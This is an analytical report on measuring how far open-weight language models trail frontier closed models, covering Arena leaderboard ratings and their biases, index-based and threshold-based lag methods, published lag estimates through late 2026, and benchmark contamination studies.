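Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within days it was in the top ten of the text leaderboard, according to *AI大模型周榜*, a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese outlet IT之家 (2026). On 3 August, IT之家 gave its rating as 1485, 24 points below the leader, Claude Fable 5. With that gap, voters should prefer Fable 5 about 53% of the time. But a Google model had already led the leaderboard with a rating of 1491 on 5 December 2025, according to LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025). Kimi K3 was therefore at least seven months behind the frontier, despite its top-ten rank and the small gap in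 rating.

The figure in months is the least certain, because it compares ratings from leaderboards eight months apart. But a later leaderboard supports it. In November 2026, Kimi K3 ranked 22nd and Gemini 3 Pro, probably the Google model that had led in December, ranked 24th.

Rank depends on how many other models happen to be nearby. In this invented example, a model rated 1460 is 40 points behind the leader on two leaderboards:

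| Rating | Models on a sparse leaderboard | Models on a crowded leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 (the leader) | 1 | 1 |
| 1490–1499 | 0 | 5 |
| 1480–1489 | 1 | 9 |
| 1470–1479 | 1 | 11 |
| 1461–1469 | 1 | 13 |
| **Rank of the model at 1460** | **5th** | **40th** |

The leader should beat this model 56% of the time in both cases. The real leaderboard has become more crowded in the same way. In December 2025, a model 20 points behind the leader ranked third, but IT之家 reported that on 7 September 2026 Kimi K3 ranked 12th when it was 18 points behind.

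Ranks are also unstable when models have similar ratings. IT之家 reported that the models in 7th to 10th place on 23 November 2026 had ratings between 1501 and 1503, with margins of error from 3 to 9 points. A few hundred votes could easily reorder them. Arena therefore publishes a rank spread, the best and worst rank that the models' confidence intervals allow. In one Arena ranking from September, Kimi K3 was 23rd, with a spread from 14th to 32nd. An Alibaba model with only 3,705 votes was 21st, with a spread from 9th to 34th.

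Early ratings deserve particular caution. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that Bradley–Terry ratings are accurate only when models have similar numbers of comparisons, and that the method can make a new model look stronger than it is. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max entered in August in 5th place with 1496 points and was 22nd with 1480 five weeks later. Its fall fits that finding, but Kimi K3, which was just as new, gained four points over the same weeks.

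### Why the date of the leaderboard matters

Arena keeps re-estimating its ratings as votes arrive, and the models, voters and prompts all change. The text leaderboard had 280 models and 4.7 million votes in December 2025, 316 models and 5.4 million votes in February 2026 (Arena, 2026), and 428 models and 9.2 million votes on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). Almost half of the votes in the November total were less than a year old. By June, the site had more than 10 million users a month (Arena, 2026).

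The source of the votes has changed too. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the site has turned a tenth of ordinary single-model conversations into battles between two models since March, and has counted the resulting votes since 12 May. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder, and more of them are requests for code. Arena also found that these voters favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using, so it added terms to the fit to remove both biases.

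Ratings can change when the mix of prompts changes, even if the models stay the same. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time on casual questions and 50% of the time on coding. If coding makes up a fifth of the prompts, A wins 58% overall and leads by 56 rating points. If coding makes up half, A wins 55% and leads by 35.

New competitors can change a model's standing much more. Moonshot's Kimi K3 led Arena's leaderboard for front-end web development in July 2026. On 3 August it was second, 29 points behind the leader. By 23 November it was 22nd and 165 points behind, although its own rating had fallen by only 17 points since August. Someone who looked it up in November might conclude that Moonshot had released a weak model, even though it had been the frontier model on this leaderboard in July.

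A model's distance from the frontier at release should come from a leaderboard published around that date, ideally a few weeks later, once the model's rating has settled. A comparison of two models from different years should take both ratings from the same leaderboard.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, used arena ratings to study how US bond yields moved around 47 model releases, 23 of them open-weight. In the 15 trading days before and after a release, long-term yields fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open one. Björkegren also compared each model with the best one released by that time, because open models tended to be further from the frontier and this might have explained the opposite movements in yields. Distance from the frontier made no meaningful difference.

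The study takes all its ratings from a leaderboard dated 4 August 2025. This puts every model on one scale, but it rates models from as early as 2023 using votes from mid-2025, and investors could not have seen those ratings when the older models came out. Errors in the measured distance from the frontier would make a real effect harder to detect, so the study is only weak evidence that investors don't care how far behind a model is.

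### Length and style

Voters reward presentation as well as content. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better. A developer can therefore gain points by changing a model's formatting without making it more capable.

Arena's correction, called style control, adds the difference in style to the formula. For a single feature such as length, it is

log-odds that A wins = (θ_A − θ_B) + β(x_A − x_B)

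where θ is a model's strength, x is the length of its reply, and β is the effect of length on votes. The program estimates β together with the strengths. For example, suppose A beats B 57% of the time, which would normally mean a lead of 50 points. If the votes show that A's extra length is worth 35 points, A's corrected lead is only 15. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code that the company published, can fit models of this kind.

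The correction can change a model's distance from the frontier. In early September 2026, Kimi K3 was 12th and 18 points behind the leader with style control, which is the default. Without it, Kimi K3 was 23rd and 36 points behind. The correction isn't perfect, because a longer answer is sometimes longer for a good reason. It also can't remove the effect of anything nobody has measured, such as flattery.

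### Llama 4 and private testing

In April 2025 Meta's new open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, reached second place in the arena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts that users were puzzled because they found it worse than models ranked below it. Meta had entered an experimental version, different from the one people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) preserved, the arena's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its battles and added the downloadable version to the arena.

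The two versions of Maverick performed very differently. In an example that LMArena published with its ranking code, the experimental version was only 12 points behind OpenAI's o3. In November 2026, o3 was 120th on the text leaderboard and the released Maverick was 261st.

Later in April, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the problem went well beyond one model. They analysed 2 million battles involving 243 models and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Google had tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. A company could compare its variants' scores and publish only the best. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the arena and had complained about how rarely they appeared.

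Choosing the highest-scoring of many variants inflates the score even if the variants are identical, because scores vary by chance. The expected gain is about 1.5 standard errors for 10 variants, 1.9 for 20 and 2.2 for 50. A model with around 4,000 votes has a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 11 points too high. Arena gives the same figure in its reply, for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, and adds that the bias disappears as new votes come in.

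Singh and colleagues' simulation produced a much larger gain, but their figures conflict. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. Arena objects that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the scores vary. For 20 variants to gain 50 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27. That much variation may be plausible, since two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B that Cohere entered scored 1097 and 1059, though with margins of error of 18 to 29 points.

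Cohere also entered two identical copies of a smaller model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company can exploit the same noise by publishing only its best score.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether choosing a better variant counts as a distortion. Arena considers it a benefit of testing, since users get the model they prefer. It is a problem for measuring distance from the frontier, because a company that tests 27 variants can fit its model to arena voters in a way that a developer with one entry can't. New votes remove the luck from such a score, but not the advantage of choosing the variant voters liked best.

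### Unequal exposure

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies' models appeared much more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small company. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. More battles narrow a model's confidence interval and can give its developer more prompts to train on.

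In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that training on arena data helps with arena-style questions. But Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how many rating points the data would be worth.

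The dispute over open models' share of the battles is mostly about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put the share at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Models with open weights but a less open release make up another 29.7% in their count, which brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

Arena had officially retired 47 of the 243 models, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 had practically stopped appearing, and 64% of those were open. A retired model is no longer compared with new models or tested on new prompts, so its rating becomes more outdated as the arena changes. This makes the rating gap between an old open model and a current leader less reliable than the confidence intervals suggest.

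### What Arena has changed

LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the arena, published rules for private testing in March 2024. A developer could test an unreleased model under a code name, receive its rating and up to 20% of the votes, and withdraw the model. Arena says any developer may do this, but Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory that had.

Arena's rules are now stricter. Under the policy of 30 April 2026, Arena (2026) requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release. If the two differ, or the model isn't public within two weeks of the score's publication, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed, and marks a score from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted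 on the released model.

Under these rules, Arena would have caught the Llama 4 substitution. The rules do less to stop companies from choosing among variants, because a company can still test several and release the most popular. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time, but Arena did not promise either in its reply.

### Open and closed models in late 2026

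On 22 November 2026, closed models from Google, Meta and Anthropic held the first 15 places on the text leaderboard. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points. Kimi K3, probably the highest open-weight model, was 22nd with 1488. With a 39-point gap, voters should prefer Gemini to Kimi K3 about 56% of the time. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1482 points, too close to Kimi K3's score to tell which of the two is better.

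The gap had grown from 18 points in early September to 39, mostly because of Google's new models. Tunguz (2026), an investor who charts the best open and closed ratings, describes a longer cycle in which closed models had an enormous lead in 2023, open models nearly matched them for most of a year after DeepSeek-R1, and closed models pulled away again in 2026.

Open models were further behind in web development. Claude Fable 5.2 led that leaderboard with 1824 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 17th with 1683, so voters would be expected to prefer the Claude model 69% of the time. Points from different leaderboards aren't on the same scale, but the expected win rates show that the choice of task matters here as much as it does on benchmarks.

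### What the votes measure

The arena measures whether people find an answer clear, pleasant or useful, which fixed tests rarely do. Visitors also keep asking new questions, so developers can't simply train on known answers. But voters usually judge a reply within minutes and may not notice a subtle error. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models perform on long tasks with serious consequences.

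The rankings give some support to this criticism. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points below o3 on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but in November 2026 it ranked 97th in the text arena, ahead of o3 at 120th. In that arena, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was level with Claude Fable 5.2, a new entrant that led the web-development leaderboard. Many voters may no longer notice the difference between a good model and a better one in everyday conversation, so a small rating gap is poor evidence that a model has caught up on difficult work.

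Some models never get a rating. Arena publishes results only for publicly available models, which excludes invitation-only models such as Mythos 5. A model that was never trained to hold a conversation would do badly in a chat contest, and a small developer may not be able to keep a model online for the required 30 days. The 315 entries that Arena lists without cost data include most of the older and less popular models, but not BLOOM or Apertus, the two models from public supercomputers. The Bradley–Terry formula can't rate a model without votes, so an unrated model's distance from the frontier has to be measured with fixed tests.

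## The lag in months

Few people can judge what a gap of eight points on an index amounts to, but everyone can judge a delay of five months. Converting scores into time also puts benchmarks, combined indices and arena ratings into one unit. For a model released on date D with score S,

lag = D − T

where T is the earliest date on which a released frontier model had a score of at least S. If a new model scores 60% in September, and the first frontier model to score 60% or more came out in March, the new model is six months behind.

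### Matching on an index

The simplest method uses one index for all models and looks up T in its records. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6. The table lists the closed models that, according to Epoch AI's data, set an ECI record in the preceding year or so. Where several came out on the same day, it shows only the best.

| Record holder | Release | ECI | Days before Kimi K2.6 |
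|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | 369 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.1 | 314 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 256 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.2 | 195 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | **18 November 2025** | **153.5** | **153** |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 130 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 46 |

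Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to reach an ECI of 151.6, so Kimi K2.6 was 153 days, or 5.0 months, behind. The best earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, scored 1.4 points lower. However, a few strong models have no ECI, and one of them might have reached 151.6 before Gemini 3 Pro. If Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google released on 1 August 2025, would have scored at least 151.6, the lag is 8.6 months.

The uncertainty in Kimi K2.6's own score matters more. Its 90% interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and the same lookup at each end gives very different answers.

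| Kimi K2.6's true ECI | First frontier model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 148.4 (low end) | GPT-5 | 8.4 months |
| 151.6 (estimate) | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months |
| 159.3 (high end) | None by 20 April 2026 | Ahead of the frontier |

o3-pro falls 0.3 points short of the low end. If it had scored high enough, the lag there would be 10.3 months. The first model to reach the high end, 159.3, is GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6.

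This range is too wide, because it is calculated as if the frontier models' scores were exact. Strong models share much of their error on the ECI, so if Kimi K2.6's score is too low, Gemini 3 Pro's probably is too. If all of the error were shared, we would compare the low ends of the models' score ranges with each other, and do the same with the high ends. Gemini 3 Pro would be the first match both times, so the lag would be 5.0 months with no uncertainty, which is unrealistically precise. The real uncertainty lies between these extremes.

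Epoch AI handles this by repeatedly resampling its benchmark scores, with replacement, and refitting the index to each sample. It compares the two models' scores within each refit, so an error that affects both cancels out. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the refits.

This rule favours the follower, which can score lower in 94% of the refits and still count as level. A model with less test data passes more easily because its score varies more between refits. The rule therefore makes Epoch AI's average lag for early 2026 two months shorter than a strict comparison of scores would.

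### Frontier releases come in jumps

The frontier stays flat for weeks and then jumps, so a follower has usually beaten one record holder but not yet reached the next. For three open-weight models, the table gives the time since each of those two record holders came out.

| Follower | Last record holder it beat | Months since | First record holder at or above it | Months since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
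| DeepSeek-R1 | o1-mini | 4.3 | o1 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | o3-pro | 7.6 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5 Pro | 6.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |

The definition of the lag uses the last column, but on the same day DeepSeek-R1 could also accurately be called a four-month-old frontier model, since it had overtaken everything OpenAI released in September 2024. Similarly, Kimi K2.5 had caught up with o3 after 9.4 months, but its lag behind the frontier was shorter because GPT-5 was the first frontier model to pass Kimi K2.5's score.

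A small error in a score can change which step of the frontier the lag is measured from. Kimi K2.5 beat o3-pro by less than a tenth of a point. If o3-pro had scored a tenth of a point higher, Kimi K2.5's lag would have been 7.6 months instead of 5.7.

Another choice is whether to measure the lag only on release days. Between releases, the best open model gets older while the frontier advances. Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind on 20 April and 6.3 months behind on 28 May, although the model itself had not changed. Epoch AI includes the time between releases in its averages. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it measured the lag of the best open-weight model then available, then averaged the results.

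### Looking backward and looking forward

All these figures measure the backward-looking lag, which is the age of the frontier model that today's follower matches. Many people instead want the forward-looking lag, which is how long followers will take to match today's frontier.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how long open models have taken to match closed ones at attacking computer systems. AISI treats this lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models before attackers can download something equally capable and strip out its safeguards. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in this ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Defenders would like to know when an open model will match those two, but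 AISI could only measure the lag behind older models, and it warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the April jumps.

We can look up the forward-looking lag for past frontier models. Cloutier and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven and a half months after OpenAI released it. Their composite scores for the two models were 1.4 points apart, so a stricter definition of a match might have given another date. Many recent frontier models have not yet been matched, and leaving them out makes the average lag too short.

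Suppose open models match half of all frontier advances after 4 months and the other half after 10, so the true average lag is 7 months. They have matched all the advances made a year ago, so the average for those is correct at 7 months. They have matched only the quick half of the advances made six months ago, so the average for the matched ones is 4 months. A chart of these averages by the date of the frontier model would show the lag falling from 7 months to 4, even though the true lag had not changed. Statisticians call the lags for unmatched advances censored and can include them in the calculation as "at least six months", but most published estimates don't include them this way.

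*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 forum post, avoids the problem by dating each gap to the day an open model closed it. In the example, equal numbers of 4-month and 10-month gaps would close in a typical month, and the average would stay at 7 months. But such a chart is slow to show a stall. If open models stopped improving, no more gaps would close, so the chart would not show the lag growing, while a daily average like Epoch AI's would start to rise at once.

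### Timing the crossing of thresholds

The same forum post contains the most detailed example of a second method, which measures the lag on each benchmark separately and needs no index. For most benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* sets thresholds at 5%, 10%, 15% and so on, then measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model crossing each one. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, so each of those gaps is 4.3 months. The post collects about 110 such gaps from 17 benchmarks. If the same two models appear at several thresholds of one benchmark, it counts that pair once.

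This method tends to give longer lags than matching on an index. Here is an invented case, in which an open model scores 52% in October and no earlier open model reached 40%:

| Threshold | First closed model to cross it | First open model to cross it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | January (scored 42%) | October | 9 months |
| 45% | April (scored 47%) | October | 6 months |
| 50% | July (scored 53%) | October | 3 months |

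The average gap is six months, but the open model's lag is three months because the frontier reached 52% only in July. The average measures how long the gaps had been open when the model closed them. The same distinction applies to Kimi K2.5, which appears in the data with a gap of around ten months on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. A reader who questioned the figure was told that Kimi K2.5 itself was less than ten months behind, but had closed a gap that had been open that long.

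Threshold timing also requires that every important model took the test, and few benchmarks come close to that. The same reader pointed out that METR had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025. If a benchmark leaves out the open model that would have crossed a threshold first, the measured lag keeps growing until a later open model takes the test and crosses it. The post's writers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge for each threshold whether a missing model would have changed the result much, and they dropped the thresholds where it would have. They overruled some of its decisions, always to restore a dropped threshold. They published the reasons for each decision so others can check them, but the sample still depends on judgment.

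Luck affects the first crossing too. Suppose five closed models all have a true ability of 48% on a test, with a standard error of 2 points. Each has a 16% chance of scoring above 50%, so the chance that at least one does is 58%. If testers run only one open model of the same ability, the open side's chance is 16%. The closed side will therefore tend to cross first even though its models are no better. The post acknowledges this bias, known as the winner's curse, but doesn't correct for it. The bias also affects matching on an index, since a record holder is more likely than other models to have had a lucky score, but averaging over many benchmarks reduces it.

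### The distance between trend lines

A third method smooths out the jumps. It fits one line to the best closed models' scores over time and another to the best open models', then measures the horizontal distance between them. If the closed line rises by b points a year, and on date D it is at C while the open line is at O, then the closed line was at O some time earlier, and

lag = (C − O) / b

A straight line fitted by least squares to the 12 closed models that set an ECI record from September 2024 to March 2026 rises 12.8 points a year. The line for the seven open-weight models that set a record among open models, from DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K2.6, rises 8.6 points a year. On 20 April 2026, the closed line is at 158.80 and the open line is at 150.65, a gap of 8.15 points. The closed line rises that much in 8.15 / 12.8 = 0.64 years, so the lag is 7.6 months.

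This is longer than Kimi K2.6's lag of 5.0 months for two reasons. Kimi K2.6 scored a point above the open line, and its lag was measured against actual models, whose best score rises in steps. The closed line passes Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6 in late September 2025, but no actual model reached it until Gemini 3 Pro in November. Measured against the closed line, Kimi K2.6 was 6.7 months behind.

Dividing the same gap by the open line's slope instead gives an estimate of the forward-looking lag, about 11 months. It is longer here because open models were gaining fewer points a year than closed ones, so the gap was growing. In January 2025 the lag was only 2.8 months.

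These figures are fragile because they come from so few models. Removing o1-mini, the earliest model on the closed line, changes the lag for January 2025 to 3.7 months, but barely changes the lag for April 2026. Extrapolation is even riskier. The open line doesn't reach GPT-5.4's score until December 2026, but Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's index in June.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, by Dborin, extrapolated in the opposite direction, extending a shrinking lag until it reached zero on the date in the title. On that day, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading open-weight model 93 days behind.

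### Published results

Most published lags are between open-weight and closed models, because public debate has focused on that gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), an online chart, shows the lag, defined as D − T, for 23 open models that each beat all earlier open models on Artificial Analysis's index. The table below lists its latest result with other published lags.

| Source and date | Method | Followers | Lag |
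|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | Best open-weight model at each date | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, daily average for January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model at each date | 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Several benchmarks combined | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Threshold crossings on 17 benchmarks | Open models that crossed first | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
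| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity tasks and simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Questions about photos of furniture assembly | Open-weight models | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | ECI for cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
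| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days (3.1 months) |

Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the gap at 6 to 18 months throughout the history of open models. This range is an experienced observer's overall judgment, and none of the measurements in the table is close to 18 months.

### Why the results differ

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, was behind the frontier vary widely with the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag at 2.2 months, and CAISI's evaluation puts it at about 8. On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model for such work even at its release.

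The figure of 2.2 months is probably too low. It is measured from the release of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, on the assumption that this was the first closed model to match DeepSeek V4 Pro. But five older closed models score higher than Sonnet 4.6 on the ECI, the earliest being Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. If Gemini 3 Pro was the first to match DeepSeek V4 Pro, the lag was 5.2 months.

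The results for GLM-5.2, from June 2026, are closer together. It matched GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's index, which makes it 3.4 months behind. CAISI placed it about level with GPT-5.2 overall, or 6.1 months behind, and with Claude Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity, or 4.3 months behind. AISI also found it comparable to Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels of its 70 short tasks.

The simulated attack, a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, gave a longer lag. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is 6.7 months older than GLM-5.2. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to carry out such a long plan. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

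The table gives mixed evidence on whether open models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general. Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity and 4 months in general, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite. The two Epoch AI figures also come from different months, and the April jump in capability from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came between them. A comparison of fields should use the same follower and the same date.

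The lag also depends on which models count as followers. On the day Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If the threshold study is restricted to Chinese open models, the gap changes little from July 2024 onward but is notably larger before then, when Meta's Llama models were the best open models. The lag is longer still if the followers must also fit on a consumer graphics card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that such models matched the frontier within a year.

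The choice of release date can also change the lag by a week or two. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Using the date for the weights adds 12 days to the lag, which is a lot when the total is about 90 days.

These differences make it hard to tell whether open models are catching up. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* instead finds that the gap peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. AISI also found that the gap in cybersecurity narrowed, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

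The peak of 9.8 months is doubtful. Models from 2024 score near the floor of Artificial Analysis's current index, so their order is noisy. The chart's notes say the same of models from 2023. On that index, DeepSeek-V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus. On the ECI, which keeps older and easier tests, it was 6 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus and only 3.4 months behind the frontier. Without that peak, there is little sign of a long decline. Epoch AI's averages rose from three months to four, but the first covers almost three years and the second only five months, so they don't establish a trend either. The lag on general tests has probably stayed within a few months of its early 2025 level, with large swings from one release to the next.

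### What a month is worth

A lag of four months is a larger gap in capability when the frontier is moving faster, so the gap widens if the lag stays constant while progress accelerates. In four months, the frontier gains about 4.7 ECI points at its pace since reasoning models appeared, compared with only 2 at the pace of models without reasoning. On Epoch AI's furniture test, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If it rose steadily, a model seven months behind would score 36 percentage points lower.

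The lag also doesn't measure how far the frontier has moved since it passed the follower's level. When Kimi K2.6 came out, it was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points, but the lag grew by only three days. Similarly, in June GLM-5.2 matched a model only 3.4 months old, but it scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

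A lag in months doesn't show how large the score gap is. This is clearest for a model in second place, whose lag is the age of the leader whatever the two models score. According to Willison, Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. If Opus 5.5 had scored 78, the lag would have been the same. A lag should therefore always be reported with the score gap to the best model on the same date.

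The lag in months also leaves out price. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task at its developer's list price, and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. If an open model matches a closed one from five months ago at a small fraction of the price, that capability was not available at the frontier for that price five months ago, and someone with a fixed budget may not be behind at all.

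## Contaminated tests, selected tests and unequal test conditions

When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, the tests in its own report put the model about two months behind the frontier. A US government evaluation put it about eight months behind. Both calculations were correct, but they used different tests. A test can mislead if a model has already seen the questions, if the developer trained for that kind of test or reported only the good results, or if testers ran one model under better conditions than another.

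### How questions get into training data

Contamination rarely requires cheating. *K2-Horizon* describes three ways it happens: web pages quote test questions, developers generate training text from benchmark problems, and public datasets sometimes include a benchmark's test set.

Developers usually search for contamination with n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. They list every sequence of, say, eight tokens in a benchmark and look for the same sequences in their training documents. *K2-Horizon* (2026) searched its training data for questions from 208 benchmarks and removed documents that matched the 18 benchmarks it reports. At most 0.026% of the documents in any type of data matched, but that is still up to 260 documents per million, more than the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond.

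Eight matching tokens can also be a coincidence. In *Apertus*, the report on the Swiss model of that name, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) therefore added a second step when cleaning the post-training data. For each eight-token match, they added up all overlaps of at least five tokens between the training example and the test question, and removed the example if the total was more than half the question's length.

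This search found hundreds of translated benchmark problems. In one case, the training data contained an English exercise on simplifying a fraction with square roots, and the benchmark contained the same exercise in Urdu. The instructions had no words in common, but the formula was identical, which gave a match ratio of 0.62. The method probably works much less well for translated history questions, which have no formula to match. *K2-Horizon* warns that its own search won't find translated or paraphrased questions.

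Removing the contaminated examples made little difference to Apertus's scores. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version on a public dataset with and without these examples. Its average score on 13 benchmarks was 0.470 with them and 0.466 without them. Its scores on MGSM, a test of school mathematics in several languages, fell by about one percentage point when they were removed.

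### What the searches miss

A training example can give away the solution to a test question without sharing any of its wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. They searched for semantic duplicates in the published training data of Olmo 3, covering all the data used after pretraining and 1% of the pretraining data. For each test question, they picked out the passages closest in meaning and had a language model judge whether these were duplicates.

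Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and of 76% of the harder problems from the CodeForces programming contests. They tested developers' filters on these duplicates, and none removed more than 6.5% of them. They also found that the Olmo team's filter had missed word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The team has since corrected this.

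The definition of a semantic duplicate is broad. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and many programming textbooks have a similar exercise. By this definition, a student who had worked through one of those textbooks would also be contaminated. To separate contamination from ordinary learning, the study tested whether training on duplicates also raised scores on related benchmarks. It mostly didn't, but training on duplicates of MBPP exercises raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55% to 67%, so at least some of the gain from MBPP duplicates looks like ordinary learning.

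### How much contamination raises scores

The cleanest way to measure the effect is to train otherwise identical models with known amounts of contamination. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 34 to 344 million parameters, adding between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test questions and solutions to the pretraining data. Up to 10 copies made almost no difference to scores, but about 100 copies raised them to near the maximum.

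These models had only memorised the solutions. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero. Training on more fresh text also weakened the effect of the copies, which is reassuring for frontier models because they train on far more text. However, the same number of copies raised scores more in larger models.

Contamination that seems harmless after pretraining can also affect scores later. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared contaminated and clean models on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. They scored about the same after pretraining, but their scores differed after further training with example answers and reinforcement learning.

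A few copies of a test have a much larger effect if they appear late in training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) added three copies of six benchmarks to 10,000 clean training examples for a model with 7 billion parameters. The model averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% when trained on 15,000 clean examples. But training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average to 61.2%, so a high score isn't in itself a sign of cheating.

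Semantic duplicates can have a similar effect. Spiesberger and colleagues took three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained them on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Their scores on the other half were 10 to 11 points higher than those of models trained on clean data.

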